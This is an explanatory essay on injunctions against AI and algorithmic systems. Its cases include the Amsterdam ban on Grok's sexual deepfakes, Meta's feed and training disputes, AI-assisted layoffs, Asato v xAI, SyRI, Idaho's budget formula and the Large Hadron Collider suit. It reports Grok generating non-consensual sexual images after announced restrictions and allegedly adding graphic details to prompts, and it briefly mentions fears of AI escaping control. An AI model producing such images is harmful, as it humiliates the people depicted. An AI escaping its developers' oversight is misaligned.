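xAI could fairly object that a single video says almost nothing about how often its safeguards fail. But Offlimits did not have to establish a failure rate. Each such video breaks the law, so one was enough to raise a reasonable doubt, and the companies then had to show that their measures worked. The same reasoning would not help somebody who found a single wrong flag in a fraud system, because everyone expects a fraud system to make some mistakes.

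The companies also argued that the user creates the image and Grok is only a tool. The judge replied that an order to stop does not depend on who is liable for past images, and that xAI is the right company to prevent new ones because it controls what Grok can do. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, summarises the result as a duty on xAI and X to prevent unlawful output even though other people write the prompts.

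The judge made these orders, with immediate effect:

- xAI must not generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent.
- xAI must not produce, distribute or offer child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands.
- xAI must tell Offlimits in writing how it has complied.
- The two companies that run X must not offer Grok there for as long as Grok breaks these bans. For the American one, which does not serve the Netherlands, only the ban on undressing Dutch residents counts.

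Each of the three companies owes a penalty payment of €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million. The judge observed that if the images really were impossible to produce, as the companies said, they would pay nothing. A court can give the same answer to a defendant who says that an order is unnecessary because it already complies.

The judge banned one use of Grok's image generator, but Grok could stay online. People who used Grok to write emails or draw landscapes would be affected only if X had to remove it altogether.

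The order protects only people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) announced that the ban applied worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. This is a reasonable inference about how xAI would have to comply. xAI could try to recognise Dutch residents, though it is hard to see how it would do so from a photograph.

The Dutch order against X and Grok was the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual images, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were too slow, and events have supported that view. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X on 26 January. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) still described the outcome as pending in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for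 the EU's Digital Services Act*.

The judgment's effect on Grok is harder to establish. There seems to be no public report of an appeal, a penalty payment or xAI's written explanation to Offlimits. The companies may have complied quietly, or perhaps nobody has tested Grok and demanded the penalty. Offlimits could repeat its 9 March test at any time, so it can check compliance more easily than most successful claimants can.

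### A setting that kept resetting itself

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, had already won an order against Meta in the same court. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but the apps could switch users who chose it back to the personalised feed. In October 2025 the judge gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million.

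The case was urgent partly because of the Dutch general election on 29 October, since feeds influence what voters read. The day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year because the two-week deadline was unrealistic. Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, more than three months after the judgment, but held them back from about 4% of users until mid-March while it looked for bugs.

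Meta argued on appeal that the case was no longer urgent because the election was over. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) disagreed on 10 March, because the group was trying to end a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to receive information. It upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, reasoning that Meta could reach the old limit too quickly for it to have much effect on a company with its finances. The group had asked for €100 million. It also lost a smaller point because the judges thought most Instagram users would recognise a downward arrow as the sign for a menu.

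Meta had dropped the part of its appeal about whether its settings broke the law and announced full proceedings on that question, so the appeal ruling settles little about the Digital Services Act. The case shows that an order to redesign a product takes longer to carry out than an order to switch something off. Meta needed engineers to build and test a new version, whereas xAI could have complied on the first day by disabling image editing.

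### Layoffs at Meta

Meta also faced a request for an urgent order in California, where the test is less favourable to claimants. In April 2026 it announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the people affected sued on 13 July, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*. They alleged that AI-assisted systems had scored and ranked employees on measures such as output, which disadvantaged people who had taken medical or family leave. Wiessner reported that it appeared to be the first such case against a major American company. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* quotes Meta as saying that the decisions "were and are made by people, not AI".

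The employees asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that preserves the current situation until a judge can consider a preliminary injunction. Judge William Orrick denied the request on 17 July. The law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains how he applied each factor.

The judge found that the employees had raised at least "serious questions" about whether Meta had broken the law. But he thought an arbitrator could later make up for most of what they stood to lose, including health insurance, protected leave and unvested shares, and for the difficulty of reversing the layoffs once they were complete. For the same reason, the balance of hardships and the public interest did not favour an order.

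But four of the 26 held work visas that Meta sponsored. After losing their jobs they would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. The judge said this was likely to be irreparable harm. He still didn't stop their dismissals, but he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them, and left open the possibility of a preliminary injunction.

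On Manatt's account, the employees had done enough on the merits for the moment but lost because most of their harm was reparable. Some press coverage instead blamed the refusal on the problem of proof. The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026) quotes the judge's remark that the employees "were not in the rooms". That problem would probably decide a trial.

In October 2025, another judge of the same federal court had temporarily stopped federal agencies from dismissing thousands of people during a government shutdown. The judge called the dismissals unprecedented in the *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The unions in that case objected to the public decision to lay people off during a shutdown, whereas Meta's employees objected to how Meta had chosen them, which only Meta knew.

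Even if the 26 had won their order, Meta could have kept using the software, because they had asked only that it keep them in their jobs and preserve its data. Such an order may be more useful to people a company has already scored than one that stops the software, but it would not protect employees scored later.

### Training on people's posts

In spring 2025 Meta told European users that from 27 May it would train its AI models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent ban. It had a good argument for urgency, because it is very difficult to remove the influence of particular posts from a trained model. The facts were also clear, since Meta had announced its plan.

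On 23 May, four days before the training was due to start, the court refused to block it. It held provisionally that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI, which the GDPR accepts as a basis for using personal data without consent. It saw no less intrusive method that would be equally effective. Users could object to the training or make their posts private, and the posts concerned were already visible to anyone.

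This reasoning is weakest for people who are not Meta's customers. Someone who appears in a friend's public post may have no account, no notice of the plan and no setting to change. But the association had to show that the training was probably unlawful, and the court thought it was probably lawful. In the Grok case, by contrast, neither side defended the images.

If the Cologne court had taken the opposite view of the law, an order would have been practical, because Meta could have left European posts out of the training data and carried on with everything else.

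### One woman's claim in London

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, had publicly criticised Musk and Grok. In January 2026, users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her, including a video depicting preparations for an assault. On 3 June she sued xAI in the High Court for misuse of private information and breaches of data-protection law, according to *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). She wants damages, an acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully, and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her.

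The company, now called SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports its main arguments. The company says it has removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that the remaining images cannot infringe her privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious. It also says that it did not decide what users typed and that she is not entitled to the order.

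The argument about users is similar to the one that failed in Amsterdam, but it matters more in London because Asato also wants damages, and to get them she must show that the company is liable. She replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details of its own and publishing the results from an account it controls. If she is right, the company will find it difficult to present itself as the supplier of a neutral tool.

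The argument about realism is new. A viewer who knows that a picture is fake learns nothing true about the woman in it, and privacy law has traditionally protected true information. But the humiliation does not depend on anyone being deceived. The Dutch judge avoided this difficulty because the GDPR claim concerned the use of a real person's photograph, regardless of whether viewers believed the result. Asato's data-protection claim lets her avoid it in a similar way.

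The order she wants may also be harder to carry out than the Dutch one. To block images of one woman, Grok would have to recognise her in any photograph a user uploaded, which means keeping some record of her face. A rule against undressing any real person would not require such a record and would also protect people who can't afford a lawsuit, but a judge hearing one woman's claim may be reluctant to order it.

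Asato appears to be waiting for a trial and, as far as published reports show, has not asked for an interim order. If she did, the company could point out that it had already removed the worst images. She could reply with tests like those of Offlimits. Reuters found in early February that Grok was still producing sexualised images after xAI had announced new restrictions, even when reporters said that the people shown did not consent.

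### What the benefits claimants would have to show

The city decides to freeze payments, but the claimants might also sue the vendor because it hosts and maintains the software. In either case, they would have trouble getting the kind of evidence Offlimits had. Anyone can open a Grok account and try a prompt, but submitting invented benefit claims to see which ones the city's system flags could itself be fraud. The claimants would depend on records that the city and the vendor hold, as Meta's employees did.

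Their legal case is also less clear, because no statute sets the 10% limit and even a rate of 30% is not unlawful in itself. In Cologne, the facts were undisputed, but the consumer association lost because it could not persuade the court that they amounted to a breach. The claimants would therefore do better to rely on a specific legal duty, such as a duty to hear people before cutting off their income.

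They do have one advantage, because a judge worried about fraud would find it much easier to end the automatic freezes than the whole system, just as the Amsterdam judge could ban one kind of image and leave the rest of Grok alone.

Under the American test, the claimants' first problem would be showing irreparable harm. The city can pay arrears, so a judge might treat six weeks without benefits much as Judge Orrick treated lost pay. The claimants' lawyers should look for people in a position like the four visa holders', such as those with an eviction notice or an interrupted course of treatment. They would also need evidence that the freeze caused that harm. However, a narrow order might protect only the claimants they choose.

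The speed of the case would still matter. If it took 50 days from letter to judgment, as in Amsterdam, the system would flag about 330 people before the judge ruled, and by the claimants' figure about 100 of those flags would be wrong. If it took six months, as Asato's claim has already taken, the city would flag about 1,200 people.

The most useful precedent for the claimants may be Judge Orrick's requirement, made while refusing the order, that Meta explain four of its decisions before it had lost anything. At the start of their case, the claimants could similarly ask the judge to have someone independent check 50 random flags within two weeks. At four hours per flag, this would take 200 hours. The city might object to the cost, but the check would be much less disruptive than a pause. If 15 of the 50 flags were wrong, the claimants could return to court with evidence of the error rate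 that they could not have gathered themselves.

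## What happened when people challenged algorithms used by governments?

Companies may generally use any software that the law does not forbid, but a public authority usually needs a law that allows it to act, must follow set procedures when it makes rules, and must respect constitutional rights. If it fails to meet any of these requirements, the people affected can ask a court to stop its system without first proving that the system makes too many mistakes. They also don't have to rely on the vendor's contract, so the limits that *Astra* puts on lawsuits over public contracts don't apply to them.

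People have won court challenges to government algorithms in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Argentina. Some of these victories lasted years and others months, largely because authorities could fix some faults much more easily than others.

### Missing notices and loose rules

In 2016 Arkansas's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home help disabled people would get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses had previously made these decisions. Some of the people affected sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

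On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule allowing its use. He based the ruling on the department's failure to give the public adequate notice of the change, not on the size of the cuts. The programme served about 8,800 people at the time.

The department proposed an emergency rule, and a committee of state legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). On 21 May Griffen ordered the department a second time to stop using the formula and told its lawyers to explain why he should not hold it in contempt of court. He later held it in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp disagreed, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented" the ban by turning to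 the legislature, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

While its appeal against the ban was pending, the department adopted a new rule by the correct procedure, and the trial court lifted the ban. The department still wanted the Supreme Court to rule on the original dispute, but in April 2019 the justices dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). The ban had lasted less than 11 months. The claimants had forced the state to consult the public but had not won a right to have nurses decide.

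South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). Cameras scanned crowds at large events, and software compared the faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued the force. He lost in the High Court but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

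The judges held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the risks to people's data properly, or to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept the supplier's refusal to disclose its training data as an excuse. But they rejected Bridges's argument that the intrusion on his privacy was out of proportion to the benefits.

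*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* was the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology (Tomlinson, 2020, *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*). The court declared the force's past use unlawful but did not ban future use. The force revised its policies and by 2023 was scanning crowds again. The case gave people in South Wales clearer rules, which helps those who fear a badly run system but does little for those who object to the police using facial recognition at all.

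### Searching for people who were not on the list

Buenos Aires also had a facial-recognition system, which a local law allowed police to use only to find fugitives on a national list. The digital-rights group O.D.I.A. brought an *amparo*, a fast court action for protecting constitutional rights, and in April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema* traces the order to the detention of a woman who should not have been on the list.

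The city challenged Gallardo's order, and in July its highest court upheld the challenge and removed him from the case, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). But on 7 September another judge ruled that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. The city lost again in April 2023. The human-rights group CELS said the city had illegally used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list (Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el gran hermano porteño* (2023)). A CELS lawyer said evidence gathered during the lawsuit had shown which data the city was looking up.

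The September judgment was unusual because the judge treated privacy as a collective right, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* notes. That approach suits street cameras because they cannot exempt a single passer-by who has won a lawsuit. It also avoids the limit that American claimants have faced since *CASA*.

The system was still suspended in January 2026, nearly four years after Gallardo's order. By then several Argentine provinces were introducing similar systems, according to Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2026). Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) also describes a wider expansion of mass surveillance by the national government. The judgment stopped one city from using cameras to search for fugitives, but officials elsewhere could still start such searches under their own laws.

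### A fraud detector that nobody could check

The Dutch case is the closest to the invented city's. The government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and other areas. Public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to combine their records about people. The software assigned points for each warning sign. One example the government gave was owning several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time. Analysts examined cases that passed a threshold. If a case still looked suspicious, the minister sent the public bodies a risk report, which could lead to an investigation. The government did not tell the people concerned.

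Four rights groups and others sued in March 2018, and the trade union FNV joined them. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled in their favour, finding that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out the reasoning.

1. Fraud is a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion on privacy, and the government may in principle use risk profiles to find it.
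2. The intrusion must be proportionate, and people need safeguards against abuse.
3. The law did not disclose the warning signs or how the model worked. The government told the judges that the model was a simple decision tree and that inspectors had validated it, but they had no means of checking this.
4. Software of this kind can discriminate by accident. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and nobody outside could tell whether it had dealt with the risk.
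5. Without that information, or other safeguards to make up for its absence, the judges could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate.

The groups did not have to prove that SyRI was inaccurate or biased. The government lost in The Hague mainly because of secrecy, which had weakened the outsiders' case in *Astra*.

The judges ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the four groups or the people whose interests they represented. They did not order the government to switch anything off, publish the risk models or delete the data. They also held that one party, the national council representing benefit claimants, could not bring the case. A city that sets up a Claimants' Association would need to make sure the association can sue.

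The government complied anyway. In April 2020 the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020) that it would not appeal and would not process any new request to use SyRI. No projects were running at the time, and there had been only five since the law took effect. The ministry also admitted that SyRI had not proved itself as a way of fighting fraud. SyRI was therefore easy to give up, and a government that depended on its software might have fought much harder.

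The judgment also led the Dutch employment agency to review its own fraud systems and many councils to question theirs, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*. The tax service switched off a fraud system, though the data-protection authority was also investigating it.

SyRI has not returned, but a new Dutch law on sharing data took effect in March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships that deal with matters such as organised crime and money laundering (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). People receive a notice when the partnerships exchange data about them, which SyRI's law did not provide for. Computable reports that FNV and the claimants' council still fear the law will lead to another scandal like the one in which the tax service wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

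### A formula that nobody had tested

Idaho pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of an institution. An assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and software turns the answers into a yearly budget. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and adjusted the total for her other answers.

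In July 2011 Idaho sent out notices that cut people's budgets without properly explaining why. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil-liberties group that represents them, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called the reasons "trade secrets". The people affected sued in January 2012. A federal judge, Lynn Winmill, restored their old budgets while the case continued and later extended that protection to everyone in the programme.

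In March 2016, Judge Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the software was too unreliable for the state to use in cutting people's benefits. He relied mostly on evidence from the state's own files and staff.

- The department had begun with 3,512 records to build the formula but could use only 733 of them. One of the discarded records gave a person's budget as $24 million.
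- Officials estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of people. They had never checked how many.
- When staff reconsidered individual budgets, they raised 62% of them. The department then abolished this review. (The figure probably overstates the general error rate, since people with unusually low budgets had the most reason to ask.)
- The department had planned regular tests, but its lawyers advised it to stop testing during the lawsuit.

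People could appeal, but the department had not written down the standard they had to meet and gave no reasons when it turned them down. Most needed help to appeal, and 859 had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that such people could appeal, the programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Winmill held that the state was cutting people's benefits arbitrarily, violating their constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure. But he did not order the state to switch the software off. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, so he told both sides to agree on a plan to improve and test it. He also required written standards for appeals and a helper for everyone who needed one.

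The state then promised in a settlement to replace the software, with a target of 2019. It missed that target and a later deadline of June 2022 set by Winmill. It had chosen a new assessment whose publisher refused to let disabled people see the user's manual. Winmill ruled that the state could not keep the manual secret, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt, although he said it was a close call because officials had made serious efforts. He ordered the department to pay the claimants' lawyers for one year of monitoring. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise the reform of a state agency (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025). In January 2026 the department said it was back to "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's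 *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

The claimants are better off than these delays suggest, because each person's budget stays at the highest level she has received since 1 July 2011 until a new system is ready (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*). The old software still runs, but it can no longer reduce anyone's budget below that level. The state can still save money in other ways. The January document sets out an option for legislators that would leave payment rates for some care providers 10% lower than before September 2025, and a protected budget is of limited use if providers stop offering care at those rates.

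### San Francisco's surveillance law

Claimants in these cases relied on general duties, but some American cities have written a specific right to sue into their surveillance technology laws. San Francisco adopted such a law in 2019 and also banned facial recognition by city departments. The California Court of Appeal's *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023) describes how the law's approval procedure works.

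1. A department that wants to use a surveillance technology needs a written policy for it, which a city technology committee helps to develop.
2. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, must approve the policy by passing an ordinance. Until then the department generally may not buy, borrow or use the technology.
3. "Any person affected" by a breach may sue the city for an injunction or a declaration that it broke the law.

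As an exception, a department may keep using technology it was already using when the law took effect in July 2019, until the Board decides.

Hope Williams and two other activists sued under the law after the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020. The police had used a business association's network of more than 300 cameras for eight days without the Board's approval, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that represented the activists. The city accepted that they had standing to sue. In February 2022 the trial judge ruled against them, treating the cameras as exempt because the police had used the same network for 24 hours during Pride in June 2019, a few weeks before the law took effect.

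The activists appealed, but in September 2022 the Board approved a policy that let the police use private cameras. In June 2023 the appeal judges dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the police had broken the law, and awarded the city its appeal costs. They reasoned that the activists had asked only for an injunction and a declaration, and that neither could now remedy anything.

The Board's vote was the democratic decision the law was meant to produce, and it included some limits and an expiry date, but it came more than two years after the protests. A right to a small fixed payment for each past breach would probably have let the case continue, because a judge could still have awarded the money. The clause drafted for the Claimants' Association gives up damages, so a case brought under it could end the same way.

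In March 2024 San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which loosened the law. The police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board. During that year, residents can no longer sue on the ground that the Board has not approved it.

### How long the stops lasted

| System | Fault | What the court did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
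| Arkansas care hours | No proper public notice | Banned it in May 2018 | Ban lifted within 11 months, after a new rule |
| South Wales facial recognition | Rules too loose; bias not checked | Declared past use unlawful | Police resumed under revised policies |
| Buenos Aires facial recognition | Unconstitutional implementation | Suspended it in April 2022 | Still off in January 2026 |
| SyRI | Nobody outside could check it | Declared its legal basis not binding in February 2020 | Government gave it up |
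| Idaho disability budgets | Unreliable, untested formula; poor appeals | Blocked the cuts, not the software | Budgets still protected; no replacement by January 2026 |
| San Francisco police cameras | Alleged lack of approval | Nothing | Board approved the practice in 2022 |

### A hearing before the freeze

The claimants in the invented city could challenge a missing public notice, as in Arkansas, but the city could publish one within weeks. American claimants could also argue, as in Idaho, that the city breaches due process, because it freezes payments as soon as the software flags someone and hears that person's side later, if at all. This challenge is stronger because the city would have to change how it treats people to resolve it.

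Winmill used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a judge weighs three factors, including what the person stands to lose (here, six weeks' income) and the risk of a mistake, along with how far a better procedure would reduce that risk. Idaho itself estimated that 10% to 15% of budgets were too low, and Winmill thought this called for regular testing and a robust appeal. The claimants could therefore argue from the vendor's promised 10% without having to prove their own, higher figure.

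The third is the burden on the government. If half of the 200 people flagged each month asked for a hearing and each case took four hours, the city would need 400 hours a month, or about three full-time caseworkers. The city would also lose the money it paid before the hearing to people who were committing fraud.

The city's best reply is that in *Mathews* itself the Supreme Court let officials stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because those benefits were not based on financial need. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing before officials ended welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. The city could say that it only pauses payments and later pays what it owes, but someone who cannot buy food this month is in a position much closer to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

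A judge who agreed could let the city keep using the software but forbid it to freeze anyone's payments before offering that person a hearing. The claimants would still have to meet the usual tests for a pretrial injunction. If the city took three months to set up hearings, the order would prevent about 600 immediate freezes, of which 60 to 180 would have been wrong.

Hearings would help only if claimants could find out why the software had flagged them. Idaho had to give reasons and open its assessment records, and it lost a supplier because the manual for its next assessment was secret. The hypothetical city should get the vendor's consent to disclosure before signing the contract.

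In Europe, the claimants could instead rely on the SyRI ruling and argue that nobody outside the city can check the fraud model. The city might respond by publishing how the model works and restarting the freezes. If it also had to publish test results, the Association would finally learn the model's error rate.

Suing in the United States has an advantage for an association with little money, because courts can order a government that loses a civil-rights case to pay the winners' lawyers. In 2016, before the Idaho case was over, Judge Winmill awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work. The groups that defeated SyRI received €3,250.51 for their legal costs.

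## Can a court stop a system over harm that has not happened yet?

In all of those cases, officials had already used the system on people. Suppose instead that the invented city has signed its contract but will not switch on the fraud system until next month, so nobody has lost any money yet. The vendor promises that no more than 10% of the system's 200 monthly flags will be wrong, so the city can expect up to 240 wrongful freezes in the first year. Like the neighbour whom the system had never flagged, each claimant would probably lack standing in federal court. Somebody whom the city had flagged in a trial run would have a better case.

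The judge in that case could at least estimate the harm. Some researchers fear that the most advanced AI models could help somebody make a biological weapon, or could escape their developers' control. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nobody can calculate that risk the way an auditor calculates an error rate, and money could not make up for the loss.

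### Why courts resist

Judges sometimes act before anyone is hurt. They order violent partners to stay away, and they have stopped people who might reveal trade secrets from joining a rival company. *The Black Hole Case*, by the American law professor Johnson (2009), explains why judges rarely go further. In an ordinary injunction case, the judge knows what will happen and has to decide whether the law forbids it. For example, an airport that extends its hours will certainly make more noise, and the dispute is over whether its neighbours have a right to quiet. When someone claims that an activity is too dangerous, the judge has to predict whether it will cause an accident. Negligence law offers little help because it requires an injury. Someone who drives carelessly all day without hitting anybody owes no compensation, and the police and regulators normally deal with him.

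Federal courts also require an imminent injury, which people who fear slow or uncertain harm often fail to show. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed young people's challenge to how officials discount future harm when they assess climate change (Adler (2026), *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*). In June it rejected another group's challenge to President Trump's orders promoting fossil fuels. The judges found the alleged injuries too speculative to trace to the orders, and the remedy beyond a court's constitutional powers, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026).

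If an agency has approved the activity, judges usually defer to the agency, especially on scientific questions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

### The lawsuit to save the Earth

In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva, owned by the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, that smashes subatomic particles together. They were Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. They feared that the collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other runaway reactions.

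The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Even if they had won, the law would have required only a study.

Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* in September 2008. She held that the Large Hadron Collider was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid $531 million towards it, less than 10% of the cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She accepted that the scientific debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but held that Congress had not passed the National Environmental Policy Act so that such debates could take place in court, and that they belonged in the political process.

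Wagner appealed and lost on a different ground. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that speculative fear of future harm is not an injury that gives someone standing to sue. It added that an American study would not have stopped the collider, since CERN controlled it and the claimants had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. CERN is also immune from legal process in France and Switzerland, where the collider is. By the time of the ruling, the collider had been running at high energy for months, and no court had ruled on whether it was safe.

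The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*, a summary of a brief opposing the claimants, calls the suit an attempt at a "judicial veto" of valuable research. Johnson thinks a court should have heard the question, and he tries to work out how the court could have answered it.

### Multiplying a tiny chance by a vast loss

The obvious method is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause:

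$$R = P \times L$$

Here *R* is a measure of the risk that a judge could compare with the project's benefits. If the loss of the whole Earth is infinite, then *R* is infinite for any probability above zero, and the judge must stop the project. If the probability is exactly zero, *R* is zero. The physicists had reported no risk "of any significance whatsoever", which could mean a probability of zero or a very small one.

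Richard Posner, the judge who wrote the injunction formula, avoided treating human extinction as an infinite loss by giving it a dollar value. For an earlier collider on Long Island, he estimated benefits of $2.1 billion and costs of $1.7 billion over ten years. He put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10 million a year and the loss, after discounting, at $500 trillion. Over those ten years, the risk added an expected cost of $500 million, leaving the project with a net loss of $100 million.

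Posner admitted that he had plucked the figure for benefits out of the air. Johnson replaced two of the guesses with others that were no less plausible, and the project came out $1.1 billion ahead. (He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations. With it, the gain is about $950 million.) The loss itself can take almost any value:

| How to value the end of humanity | Loss |
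|---|---|
| Posner: $50,000 a life, doubled for future generations | $600 trillion |
| $5 million a life, the usual figure from studies of wages in dangerous jobs | $30 quadrillion |
| $129,000 for each year of life until the Sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion |
| American common law, which awards nothing for death itself | $0 |

Johnson concludes that judges cannot decide such a case with this sum. He proposes that they ask how far they can trust the people who say the project is safe, a kind of question courts handle every day. Judges would consider how new the underlying theory is, how likely mistakes are in the data or the calculations, whether the group discourages doubt, and whether the experts have something to gain.

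CERN did badly on these questions. Physicists had twice abandoned their main safety argument on black holes within a decade. In 1999 they thought colliders would be too weak to make any, and in 2003 they thought any black holes would evaporate. By 2008 they argued that some would grow too slowly to matter and that the survival of certain stars ruled out the rest. Everyone who wrote the two main safety papers also had ties to CERN. Johnson does not say that a judge should have stopped the collider, and he thought disaster very unlikely.

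One weakness of his method is that any young science would do badly on it. In a small field, nearly everyone who understands the danger also works on the projects that might cause it. The collider has run for years without causing the feared disaster, which suggests that CERN was right even though its assurances looked weak by his standards.

A frontier AI developer would probably do worse in court than CERN. No settled theory predicts what a new model will be able to do, and the developer usually carries out many of the safety tests itself. CERN could also point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, and AI has no comparable natural record. CERN's scientists denied any danger, but the heads of three AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Judges normally give weight to statements people make against their own interests.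 But this statement gave no probability and named no model, so it would not prove that releasing any particular model was dangerous.

### Bacteria and alfalfa

Opponents of genetic engineering had more success with the same environmental law, because a federal agency had approved the experiment they wanted to stop. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, allowed University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. This would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered bacteria into the environment. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group, sued, and a judge halted the experiment in 1984.

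In February 1985 an appeal court upheld the halt, because the agency had not adequately assessed whether it needed a full environmental study (ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985)). The claimants did not have to show that the bacteria would cause harm. But the court lifted a wider ban on approving other such releases.

The pause lasted until officials had done more work. In March 1986 another judge upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for a company to test similar bacteria, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The company and the university both ran their tests in 1987, with no known harm.

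The second case concerned alfalfa, a crop grown mainly for hay. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture approved a Monsanto variety that could survive the weedkiller Roundup, again without a full study. Two seed farms and several environmental groups sued because they feared that the altered gene would spread to ordinary and organic crops, but they did not ask for a preliminary injunction. Over about two years, more than 3,000 farmers planted an estimated 220,000 acres of the new variety, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw.

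In 2007 a judge cancelled the approval and banned almost all further planting nationwide until the department finished a full study. The two sides' experts disagreed about "virtually every factual issue" relating to environmental harm.

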